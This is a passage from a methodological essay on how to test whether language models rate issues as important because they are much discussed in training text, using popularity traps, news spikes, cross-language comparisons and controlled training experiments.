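| Version | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular | 43.8% |
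| Direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1% |
| Reverse | Less popular than the right answer, where possible | 43.3% |

Accuracy was highest in the version with the most popular wrong answers. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. This could conceal a real attraction to popular answers, but GPT-4o rated popular wrong answers slightly more plausible on average than obscure ones, which gives the explanation little support. The small drop in the direct contest may show some attraction, but it doesn't grow as the wrong answers become more popular.

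The reverse version is also a weaker comparison than it appears, because the researchers used the baseline version when a question had too few unpopular wrong answers. This must have happened for many MuSiQue questions, since the answers that models chose in the reverse version were slightly more popular on average than the right ones. That would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular.

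Abdallah's team also cites results on individual questions as evidence. About 29% of errors in the trap version occurred on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. But on MuSiQue, models were wrong only in the trap version for 17.4% of questions, and their overall accuracy in the two versions implies that they were wrong only in the reverse version for about 17.8%. These changes look like ordinary instability, with no net pull toward popular answers.

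Accuracy did fall for some proprietary models. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% in the baseline version to 58.7% in the trap version, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, fell by 5.6 points. These drops are the best evidence in the study that popular wrong answers can mislead a capable model. However, the paper also reports that Claude chose one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time in the trap version, where both options are always wrong. Claude made errors on only 41.3% of questions in that version, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini conflict in the same way, and the paper does not explain why.

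In the version where "None of the above" is correct, the other options are one very popular name and two obscure ones. All three are wrong, so comparing them avoids the built-in correlation. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the right answer 11% of the time. If the remaining 55% was split evenly, each obscure name got about 27%. That suggests a modest preference for the popular name, although the popular name may also have been more plausible.

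### Correcting for popularity

Abdallah's team also proposes a correction called PopDebias, which lowers each option's probability according to its popularity. In their worked example, a model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. The first option is the most popular, and the third, which is correct, is the least popular. The method estimates a bias strength of 0.73 and multiplies the four probabilities by 0.27, 0.52, 0.72 and 0.68. After rescaling, the third option leads with 0.30 and the first has 0.22. A small regression, fitted on a tenth of the data with known answers, can set the bias strength for each question.

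In the trap version, the correction raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%, and Falcon-7B's from near chance to about 76%. But anyone who always chose the least popular option in that version would score 100% without reading the questions, so these gains don't show that popularity had kept the model from giving answers it had learned.

Applying the same correction to importance judgments would lower the ratings of heart disease as well as terrorism, because people discuss both a great deal. A sound correction would use only the discussion effect that remains among issues of equal magnitude, which is the estimate of *b*.

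### Holding the model's own figures fixed

The tests so far compare judgments with official magnitudes. Using the model's stated magnitudes instead helps show how discussion affects the judgments. Suppose a model rates the seriousness of diseases by death toll, from 1 to 10. Doubling a disease's exposure raises its rating by 0.3 points among diseases with equal official tolls, but by only 0.1 among diseases for which the model states equal tolls. About two thirds of the effect then comes from stated tolls that are too high for much-discussed diseases. The remaining third does not depend on the stated tolls, and a frequency preference or repeated opinion could explain it.

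Both analyses are necessary, because using only stated magnitudes would hold inflated figures fixed, so it would hide the inflation and miss the larger part of this effect.

Stated magnitudes also contain errors, which create a false discussion effect just as errors in official records do. Lehmann's team found that different wordings often produced different figures, especially from small models. Unlike an official record, a model can easily be asked again. If one answer has a reliability of 0.65, the average of four answers to different wordings has a reliability of 4 × 0.65 / (1 + 3 × 0.65) = 0.88, as long as the errors are independent. The tester should average the logarithms of the figures, so that one absurdly high answer doesn't dominate, and should ask for figures and judgments in separate conversations, so that neither influences the other.

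### A checklist

1. Calculate how many issues the test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 30 issues if the true value is 0.5, 63 if it is 0.35 and 195 if it is 0.2. For matched pairs, detecting a drop in accuracy from 92% to 80% takes about 127 pairs of each kind, and more if the pairs share issues.
2. Report the three original correlations, and give the partial correlation for several plausible reliabilities of both measures.
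3. Exclude pairs whose recorded magnitudes are too close to order with confidence, and match concordant and discordant pairs on the ratio of their magnitudes.
4. Calculate uncertainty by resampling issues instead of pairs. With 30 issues, each one appears in 29 pairs, so a single misjudged issue can produce many apparent errors. Asking the same questions again does not add issues.
5. Run the whole analysis on simulated models before using a real one. One should rank issues by their true magnitude with some random error, while the tester's records contain realistic errors of their own. Another should guess. If the analysis finds a discussion effect in either, the method is producing it. The correlation in the popular-trap test would have failed this check.
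6. Estimate the discussion effect twice, once with official magnitudes held fixed and once with the model's stated magnitudes, and report both with and without reasoning.

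## News spikes as natural experiments

Two hazards matched on death toll can still differ in other ways that affect both coverage and judgment. A burst of news lets a tester compare an issue with itself instead. Suppose newspapers write ten times as much as usual about a hazard whose toll has hardly changed. If models trained on the later text rank it higher than models trained on the earlier text do, its magnitude cannot explain the rise. This is a *natural experiment*, in which circumstances change one factor while the others stay the same.

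### Usable and unusable spikes

Air accidents could provide a usable spike. Suppose airliners have 30 fatal crashes in ten years, an average of three a year. In the eleventh year there are five, passers-by film several of them, and coverage rises tenfold. The average over eleven years is 35/11, or about 3.2 crashes a year, which is 6% higher than before. A model that judged the risk from the record should raise its estimate by about 6%, so a far larger rise would suggest that it was responding to the coverage. The question has to be about the long-run average, because crashes in the eleventh year alone were 67% above normal, and a model asked about that year should rank them higher.

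A new epidemic is unsuitable for this test because deaths and coverage rise together, so a higher ranking may be correct. An air crash is also unsuitable if it reveals a design fault in a common aircraft, because future flights are then more dangerous than people thought, even though the death toll has barely changed. The best spikes in coverage have causes unrelated to the danger, such as an anniversary or a television drama.

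### Competing news as a source of chance variation

Economists have found a source of variation in coverage that is closer to random, which is the other news competing for space on the same day. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. That day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine shooting, and the American networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. The American ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster, which released relief money, but made no declaration for the later one.

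Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The networks' evening news covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19%. Severe disasters attract both coverage and relief, so the two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two measures of competing news. One was whether the disaster struck around the time of an Olympic Games. The other, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. Neither measure was significantly related to the number of people a disaster killed or affected.

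When news pressure rose by 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *not surprising and yet* (2007), a disaster during the Games needed three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one at another time.

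If competing news reduces relief only by displacing coverage, dividing its effect on relief by its effect on coverage gives the effect of coverage on relief. Competing news then serves as an *instrumental variable*, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the factor under study. For news pressure the result is 3/4, meaning about three of every four disasters that lost coverage to other stories also lost relief. The Olympic figures give 6/5, which is impossible for a probability and shows how imprecise these estimates are. Using both measures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. This estimate applies to disasters whose coverage depended on what else was in the news. Across all disasters, they think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points, because many would have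 received relief, or gone without it, regardless of coverage.

The calculation fails if the Olympics distracted officials directly. When the researchers left out four politically charged summer Games, the link between the Olympics and relief was equally strong, which makes that explanation less likely. The researchers could not determine why coverage affected relief. It may have made officials think a disaster was more important, but officials may also have wanted good publicity or expected voters to demand action.

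A tester could ask language models to rate the seriousness of the same disasters. Among disasters of the same type and toll, those that coincided with the Olympics should have slightly less text about them, for reasons unrelated to their severity. If a model rates them as less serious, the smaller amount of discussion is a likely cause. But this test has little statistical power. Suppose television coverage raised a model's rating of a disaster by one point out of ten. The Olympics lower the chance of coverage by only 5 percentage points, so they would lower the average rating by 0.05. Only 448 of the disasters in the data struck around an Olympics, so if ratings vary by about a point among similar disasters, the standard error of the comparison is also about 0.05. The test would usually miss even this large effect of coverage.

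Reduced news coverage may also affect which facts about a disaster are recorded. Relief agencies collect much of the data, and Eisensee and Strömberg lost 44% of their sample when they required figures for both the number of people killed and the number affected. A model may therefore have read fewer reports of a neglected disaster's toll, as well as fewer mentions of the disaster itself. The tester should include the toll in the question or check that the model can state it.

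### Comparing models trained before and after a spike

A large spike in coverage of one issue changes the training text far more than the Olympics do, though its timing is less random. The tester should decide in advance what counts as a spike, and could require that yearly coverage in a news archive rose at least fivefold while the ten-year average toll changed by less than 10%. The tester should then compare each qualifying issue with several control issues that had a similar toll and similar earlier coverage but no spike.

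Closely related issues make poor controls, because coverage of one can increase coverage of the other. The American networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days. Editors might also report more rail accidents after a series of air crashes. If that raised the model's rating of rail accidents too, comparing the ratings of air crashes and rail accidents would understate the effect of coverage.

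After choosing the issues and settling the wording, the tester puts the same questions to a model trained before the spike and one trained after it. The tester then subtracts the change in ratings for the controls from the change for the issue that spiked, a method called *difference-in-differences*. The invented ratings below are answers to a question about average yearly deaths, on a scale from 1 to 10.

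| Issue | Model trained before the spike | Model trained after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air accidents | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Average of the control issues | 3.8 | 4.2 | +0.4 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

The newer model gives higher ratings in general, so a tester who looked only at air accidents would estimate the effect at 1.0 instead of 0.6. The method assumes that the rating for air accidents would also have risen by 0.4 without the spike. Testers can partly check this by comparing two older models, both trained before the spike. If the rating for air accidents was already rising faster than the control ratings between those two models, the assumption is doubtful.

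To estimate the effect of doubling exposure, the tester has to know how much total exposure rose, which is less than the size of a news spike suggests. Suppose the older model's text covers ten years, with one unit of writing about air accidents in each. A tenfold spike in the eleventh year brings the total to 20 units, while a control issue with the same history reaches 11. Total exposure to air accidents is then 1.8 times that of the control, or 0.86 of a doubling. Dividing the 0.6 points by 0.86 gives about 0.7 rating points per doubling. The real 6% rise in crashes explains little of this effect. If doubling an issue's magnitude raises its rating by half a point, the rise in crashes accounts for 0.04 of the 0.6 points, and subtracting it lowers the estimate to about 0.65.

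With a single spike, chance is hard to rule out. The tester can calculate the same difference for each control issue, as if it were the one that had spiked. By luck alone, air accidents would show the largest rise among 20 issues one time in 20. With only three controls, it would be one time in four. Several spikes at different dates make a stronger test, because an unrelated change to one model is unlikely to favour the right issue each time.

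Both models should also be asked to estimate the death toll from air accidents. News of a crash often includes reminders that flying is safe, so the newer model may give a lower and more accurate figure while rating air accidents as more important. In that case, an inflated estimate of the toll could not explain the higher rating. The rating could still have risen either because air accidents were discussed more often or because more articles called air safety an urgent problem, since a spike in coverage brings both.

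### Differences between versions, and the cutoff problem

Successive versions of a commercial model differ in size, filtering and post-training as well as in the dates of their training text. Difference-in-differences removes changes that shift every rating equally, but not those that affect air accidents in particular. A more capable model may be more accurate about how rarely airliners crash, which would lower its rating for air accidents and could hide a real effect of coverage.

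A tester must also know whether the newer model learned from text about the spike. Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that this date can mislead. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well several open models predicted each version. They call the month whose text a model predicts best its *effective cutoff* for that source.

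Models trained on the Pile, a text collection, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model trained on it best predicted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in its training text were versions from before 2023. Large web collections include many old copies of a page even when the collection is new, and deduplication software often misses copies with small differences.

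The models' effective cutoffs did match the stated ones for *New York Times* articles, which accumulate over time instead of replacing one another. This is encouraging for a test based on news, but the articles ran only to July 2020 and the models were older ones trained on the Pile.

Other ways of dating a model can give different answers. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates the date a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it favours after phrases such as "In 2022 there". This method dated OLMo-7B to January 2023, a month or two before its training cutoff, while the Wikipedia method dated it to early 2020. The two results are compatible if the model learned from some recent text but from many more old copies of Wikipedia pages. Cutoffs can also differ between sources within one collection. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) notes that the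 documentation for OLMo 2 gives a cutoff of December 2023, but in the corpus the study searched, documents from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee stop in November 2022.

A mistake about the training cutoff could produce a false negative. If the "after" model was trained on hardly any reports of the crashes, its unchanged ranking would look like evidence that coverage has no influence. The tester can count articles about each crash if the corpus is open, or, for closed models, ask about details that became public only after the event. The newer model should answer correctly and the older one should not. A release date gives only an upper limit on the cutoff, and according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), that limit is firm for downloadable models but less reliable for those available only through a company's online service.

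Text about an event keeps accumulating long after it happens. A model whose training data ends a month after a crash has mostly the first reports, while a later one may also have the official investigation, court cases and anniversary articles. Waiting a year or two for the later model therefore increases the difference in exposure, but it also gives the developer more time to change other things about the model. Web search has to be off throughout, because it would give the older model text about the crashes too.

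### Models with dated training text

Some researchers avoid many of these problems by training a series of models on text up to successive dates, usually to test forecasts without giving the model knowledge of later events. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, which has a version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. Each later version continues training the previous year's model on the new year's text. There is also an instruction-tuned series that can answer questions, in which each model has 1.55 billion parameters.

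With a model version for every year, a tester can check when an effect begins. If air accidents received exceptional coverage in 2014, their importance rating relative to the controls should be steady up to the 2013 model and rise in the 2014 model. A rise that began in 2011 would need another explanation.

Continued training complicates the interpretation because the model sees the newest text last. New material can weaken what a model learned earlier, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*, so the 2014 news might have a large effect on the 2014 model that partly disappears in the next. A rise would then reflect recent text more than total exposure. *SciTBERT* (2026) instead trains a separate model from scratch for each year, on scientific papers, patents and web text up to that date. This removes the carry-over between years, but each model starts from different random numbers, so some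 of the differences between years will be due to chance. The SciTBERT models also fill in missing words and do not hold a conversation, so a tester would have to compare the probabilities they give to different issues in a blank.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that wrong publication dates can let later information into dated text, and checks for this by asking ChronoGPT about American presidents. The 1999 version correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 and missed all five later elections. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a historical model with 13 billion parameters failed a similar check.

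The larger limitation is that point-in-time models are not very capable. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, with yearly versions up to December 2024, but its model is still far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026. In Lehmann's tests with rivers and cities, the smallest models, which were about the size of ChronoGPT, did barely better than chance.

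Saved checkpoints from a training run work for this design only if the model was trained on text in date order. Developers usually shuffle the text, so a checkpoint from halfway through an ordinary run has been trained on articles from every year, only fewer of them.

### News in the prompt

A much easier test is to give a model several articles about air crashes and then ask it to rank risks. But like the availability tests described earlier, this measures how the model responds to text in its prompt, not what it learned in training.

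In most research on models and agenda-setting, researchers prompt model "agents" to play members of the public or journalists and compare their reactions with people's. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (Yousuf and Habib, 2026) reports that Yan and colleagues (2026) found such agents matched the direction of human agenda-setting effects but not their size. So if coverage makes people consider an issue more important, it shifts the agents the same way, but the size of the agents' shift is a poor estimate of the size of people's.

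*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) added news to simulated feeds and found an effect in the same direction as in a human experiment, but of a different raw size. Moving news to the top of the feed had by far the largest effect, because the agents concentrated on whatever came first. That may reflect how models process long prompts more than how people read the news. Effect sizes also vary between models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that people considered headlines favouring their own political side more credible than headlines favouring the other side. The gap was 0.86 times as large as the human one for GPT 5.2 and 0.36 times as large for another model.

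*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) measured importance directly by showing statements to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, who later rated them for truth, interest, sentiment or importance. Both groups rated statements they had seen before as truer, as psychologists had found earlier, but not as more important. But seeing a statement once is very different from being exposed to thousands of articles about a public problem, and the models of 2023 are far behind current ones.

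None of the studies described here ran the training-side test on issue rankings. The yearly ChronoGPT models would allow a small version of it without new training. A tester could first check which versions can correctly rank causes of death that have very different tolls, then ask those versions about several past news spikes and their controls.

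## Comparing a model's rankings across languages

News spikes let a tester compare an issue with itself over time, but only by using models trained at different dates. Asking one model the same question in several languages allows a similar comparison. The worldwide death toll from earthquakes is the same in any language, but Japanese text probably mentions earthquakes far more often than Portuguese text does. If a model rates earthquakes as deadlier when asked in Japanese, the death toll can't explain the difference.

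This design doesn't use figures for magnitude, so errors in death records can't distort the result, and the tester can include war, poverty and AI, which have no common unit. But it estimates only *b*, the effect of exposure, so it can't show whether the model also responds to magnitude.

### The regression

The tester compares an issue's rating in one language with that issue's average across languages, and does the same for its exposure. Ratings may also run higher in some languages than in others, so the regression allows for that too:

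> rating of issue *i* in language *l* = issue term for *i* + language term for *l* + *b* × log₂(exposure of *i* in *l*) + error

The issue term absorbs everything about an issue that stays the same in every language, including its magnitude. The language term absorbs any general tendency toward high or low ratings in a language. It also absorbs the total amount of text in that language, so *b* is the same whether the tester uses raw counts or counts per million documents.

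The invented table below gives mentions per million documents, and a model's ratings of worldwide yearly deaths on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Issue | English | Japanese | Portuguese | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 8 mentions, rating 4.5 | 64 mentions, rating 5.5 | 8 mentions, rating 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Dengue fever | 4 mentions, rating 4.5 | 4 mentions, rating 4.0 | 32 mentions, rating 6.5 | 5.0 |
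| Extreme heat | 64 mentions, rating 8.0 | 8 mentions, rating 6.0 | 8 mentions, rating 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Average rating | 5.67 | 5.17 | 6.17 | 5.67 |

Earthquakes average 5.0, and Japanese ratings average 0.5 below the overall mean, so we would expect a rating of 4.5 for earthquakes in Japanese. The actual rating is 5.5, which is 1.0 higher. Earthquakes average 16 mentions on the logarithmic scale, and the 64 mentions in Japanese are two doublings above that. Average exposure is the same in all three languages in this example, so it needs no correction. The effect is therefore 1.0 / 2, or 0.5 points per doubling. The other eight cells give the same answer, but real ratings would scatter, and the regression would find the best fit.

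The model also ranks earthquakes above dengue when asked in Japanese and below dengue when asked in Portuguese. At least one of those rankings must be wrong, and the tester can tell this without looking up either death toll.

As with news spikes, a positive *b* doesn't show whether frequency or repeated opinion caused it.

### How far public agendas differ

The design works only if discussion of an issue varies enough between languages. Public agendas vary between countries. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports what people in 107 countries named as the biggest problem in their own country. The economy came first or tied for first in 71 countries, and the median share of people naming it was 23%. Other problems varied much more. The median share naming politics and government was 8%, but in Taiwan 50% did. The median for affording food and shelter was 3%, but in Ireland,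 which has a housing crisis, the share was 49%, about sixteen times the median, or four doublings. If discussion of global problems varied half as much, the effect in the example would be a full rating point.

These figures can help a tester choose issues and languages, but like other polls they can't replace a count of exposure. They also concern national problems, whose magnitude differs between countries. A third of people in Malawi named food and shelter, for example, and hunger is a larger problem there than in most countries. Because countries share languages, the differences between languages are probably smaller than those between countries. Irish worries about housing, for instance, are mixed in a model's training data with English text from the United States, India and Australia.

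### The same names and different opinions

In an early study of this kind, *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2024) found little variation between languages. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-70B questions such as "Who is the greatest mathematician?" in ten languages. They combined 15 professions with five adjectives and repeated each question five times, giving 11,250 answers in total. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of the answers about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists. Isaac Newton was the most frequent mathematician in every language. Answers about politics varied slightly more, with Gandhi leading in most languages, but Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali.

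Goethals and Rhue call this concentration a "superstar effect". Their method makes it look somewhat stronger than it is, because the answers contained 5.8 names on average and the researchers ignored the order. Turing's 96.4% therefore counts every answer that listed him, even if he wasn't first. One of the adjectives was also "most famous", for which fame is the right criterion. Language did affect which names appeared below the top ones. The models gave more similar answers in pairs of languages with more similar vocabularies, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.53 depending on the model.

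The closest later replication used newer models and found both patterns. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. The table lists some of the claimants and how often the models named each one across the 75,896 answers.

| Claimant | In the claimant's associated language | In other languages |
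|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (movable type) | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (airplane) | 81% | 66% |
| Wright brothers (airplane) | 99% | 98% |
| Newton (calculus) | 100% | 100% |

The famous claimants appeared in every language, while the less famous ones appeared more often in the language associated with them. Across all claimants, asking in the associated language raised the odds of a mention by about 80%. A dispute over MRI scanning served as a control because its main claimants are all associated with English, and it showed little or no effect.

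The only direct check did not support exposure, a natural explanation. When Guey's team controlled for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, the odds ratio fell only from 1.59 to 1.50, and article length had no clear effect of its own. But article length is a crude measure of how much is written about a person in that language, and measurement error tends to hide an effect, so the result doesn't rule out exposure.

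A study based on survey questions gives a different impression from the superstar study. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and ethics. Eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, estimated the percentage of a country's people who chose each option. Switching from English to the country's language brought the estimates closer to the real answers in more than 82% of 240 comparisons, which covered ten countries and three ways of prompting.

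The improvement was consistent but small. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837, which closed about an eighth of the gap to a perfect match. On a question with four options, that is like moving 7% of the answers one option closer to the Chinese ones. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person gave almost the same score, 0.836. Doing both raised it to 0.859.

Other studies have found that the prompt's language matters less. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) reports that Chinese prompts didn't consistently help models simulate Chinese opinion, though they helped most models on questions about capitalism. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), switching languages rarely changed which country a model favoured.

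The superstar and survey results can both be true because they measure different parts of a judgment. Suppose a model's internal score for Shakespeare is 10 in every language, while its score for a Bengali poet is 4 in English and 7 in Bengali. The poet's score depends heavily on the language, but Shakespeare ranks first in both. A survey score based on a whole set of percentages would reflect the change. The subject also matters, since typical answers to questions about religion or family differ between societies, whereas physicists admire much the same people everywhere.

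*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a similar pattern in political tests in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the political map but usually didn't change the order of the political personas the model was playing. A test of issues should therefore record ratings for the whole list. A tester who asks only for the world's biggest problem could get the same answer in every language and miss large shifts in the ratings of issues lower on the list.

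### Other reasons for rankings to differ

None of these studies tested how models rank the world's problems by importance. If a model did rank them differently in different languages, differences in how much they are discussed in each language would be only one possible cause.

The translation may have changed the meaning of the question. The Spanish word "seguridad", for example, covers both "security" and "safety", so the Spanish question may suggest crime while the English one suggests war. The regression removes a shift that affects every issue equally, but not a shift in the meaning of one issue's name. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French and found differences between languages large enough to affect comparisons between models. It treats translation as a separate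 source of variation, alongside surface wording and the randomness of a model's answers.

The model may also take "the most important problem" to mean the most important problem in the speaker's country, which is often a sensible reading. *Location Not Found* (2026) collects questions whose correct answer depends on the place the language implies, such as a question about the minimum wage. But if a model answers for Brazil in Portuguese and for Japan in Japanese, an issue's magnitude is no longer constant across languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of magnitude from the effect of discussion.

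Post-training can affect a model differently in different languages. In a study described below, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of questions about cities when the prompt gave no cultural context, and it refused somewhat less often when the question wasn't in English. If a model is less cautious in one language, it could rank controversial issues higher or lower in that language, regardless of their exposure.

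Models also have less information to draw on in languages with little text, and guessing pulls their ratings toward the middle of the scale. If a large problem such as extreme heat is also little discussed in such a language, guessing would lower its rating, and the drop would look like an effect of the lack of discussion. Llama's answers in the superstar study may reflect this kind of guessing. Its Urdu answers contained about three names each but 558 different people in total, while its English answers contained nine names each and 401 different people in total. Some of the extra names in Urdu may reflect local knowledge, and others may be errors.

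### Why agreement between languages proves little

A model that ranks issues identically in every language may be applying what it learned from English text rather than judging by magnitude. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked models whether they agreed with 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They found few differences between languages among the six models with reasonably stable answers. They then trained two small models to favour left-wing or right-wing answers, using only English party manifestos, and the models' opinions shifted by about the same amount in all five languages.

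One language can determine a model's opinions in others, at least in small models and among related languages. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, the model answered "orange", as an American would, but it correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. It had the local knowledge, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

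Researchers have also looked for the cause inside models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of this work, describes evidence that the middle layers of multilingual models often process text in a form close to English, and that later layers convert the result into the language of the question. Anthropic found features in its Claude models that respond to the same concept in English, French and Chinese. But English may not be essential to this sharing, since *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared circuits form even when no language dominates the training text.

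Models only partly share representations between languages. For *Double Trouble* (2026), researchers trained 40 models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. Adding a second language changed how the models represented English concepts more than changing the random starting point of an English-only model did. A model's answer to a question in English may therefore still reflect discussion in other languages. Estimates of how much a model shares also depend on the measure. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared four measures on 21 models and found that they disagreed. Only one still predicted how well skills carried over between languages once the researchers controlled for model size and family.

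Sharing creates a serious problem for the regression. Suppose a model's rating depends partly on exposure in the language of the question, with weight *w*, and partly on exposure in all languages together:

> rating = issue term + language term + *b* × [*w* × log₂(exposure in this language) + (1 − *w*) × log₂(exposure in all languages)]

An issue's total exposure is the same in every test language, so the issue term absorbs it along with magnitude. The regression therefore estimates *b* × *w*. If doubling exposure everywhere would raise a rating by 0.5 points but *w* is only 0.1, the estimate is 0.05, which is too small for most tests to detect. A clear positive result is good evidence that discussion affects ratings, but a result near zero could mean either that discussion has no effect or that ratings closely track worldwide discussion.

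### Controls

Back-translation is the usual check on wording. One translator puts the question into Japanese, another puts it back into English, and the tester compares the result with the original. This catches gross errors but not every shift in meaning, since "security" can become the Spanish "seguridad", which also means "safety", and return as "security". A second, independent translation helps, because an effect that appears in only one version probably comes from its wording. Liu and colleagues used the World Values Survey's translations of its questions. A tester could likewise use existing wording wherever an official questionnaire or health agency has already named the issue in each language.

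Specifying "worldwide" in every question, as in "Which causes more deaths worldwide each year?", prevents the model from interpreting it as a question about the local area. The tester should also ask for the figures in each language. If the model can't say roughly how many people dengue kills when asked in Bengali, a low rating for dengue in that language may reflect poor knowledge.

A tester should vary the language of the question and the language of the model's reasoning separately, because the reasoning language alone can change the answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), models advised a nuclear power on whether to attack a defenceless opponent. Adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to an English prompt cut the rate of recommended strikes from 93% to 37%. Five of the nine models showed no effect of language, but they recommended a strike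 in nearly every condition. Translating the question doesn't guarantee that the model will reason in that language. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used translated prompts, but the models often still reasoned in English, so the paper treats its estimate of language sensitivity as a lower bound. Guey and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of question language and reasoning language either, because 99.2% of answers were in the language of the question.

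Asking in English and stating a country helps show whether the model is tailoring its answer to an audience. Veselovsky and colleagues asked questions in each language with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Suppose earthquakes gain 1.0 point relative to other issues when the question is in Japanese, and 0.8 points when it is in English with "I live in Japan". Most of the shift could then come from the model tailoring its answer to someone in Japan. If the English version gains nothing, Japanese text becomes a more likely explanation.

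This control has weaknesses. Naming a country made stories in Veselovsky's study more stereotyped. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) found across 12 languages that an English prompt with a persona isn't equivalent to writing in the language itself. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which included GPT-5, found that models asked about named societies understate how much those societies differ. The stated-country version may therefore gain too little even when the model is tailoring its answer.

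Finally, the tester can compare models from developers in different countries. If American and Chinese models both rate earthquakes higher in Japanese, one developer's post-training is an unlikely cause. If only one model does, its own training probably matters. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers in different countries may use much of the same web text. In Liu's study, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched American survey answers better than Chinese ones, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's.

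## Training models on text in which an issue appears more or less often

A tester who adds documents to a model's training text can set both how many discuss an issue and what they say about it. If a random draw decides that one disease appears in 1,000 documents and another in 50, nothing about the diseases themselves can explain why the model later rates them differently. Studies of news spikes and of different languages lack this control, so in those studies heavier coverage of an issue may come with more claims that it is urgent. Only an experiment that sets exposure can show causation without assuming that no other cause changed along with exposure.

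### A crossed design with invented diseases

The tester invents 40 diseases, so that the model has no prior exposure to them, and randomly assigns ten to each of four groups. Each group has a different combination of documents per disease (50 or 1,000) and worldwide deaths per year (2,000 or 200,000).

1. For each disease, have a language model write 1,000 documents, such as news reports, clinic leaflets and encyclopedia entries. Each gives the yearly death toll and says nothing about how important the disease is.
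2. For the low-exposure diseases, keep a random 50 of the 1,000, so that style and quality are the same on average in every group. The training text then comes to 21,000 documents.
3. Mix these with a much larger amount of ordinary text and continue training an open model on the mixture.
4. Train three more copies of the model, and move each disease to a different group each time, changing only the toll and the number of documents. A name that happens to sound deadly then appears equally often in every group.
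5. Ask each copy for the yearly toll of every disease. In separate conversations, ask it to rate each disease's seriousness by number of deaths, to choose the deadlier of two, and to say where an extra million dollars would do the most good. Put the same questions to the original model, to see what the names alone suggest.

If every document also gives the same yearly research budget, the diseases receive equal funding, so extra documents should not change the answer about money either.

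The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, that each hypothesis might predict. The numbers are invented.

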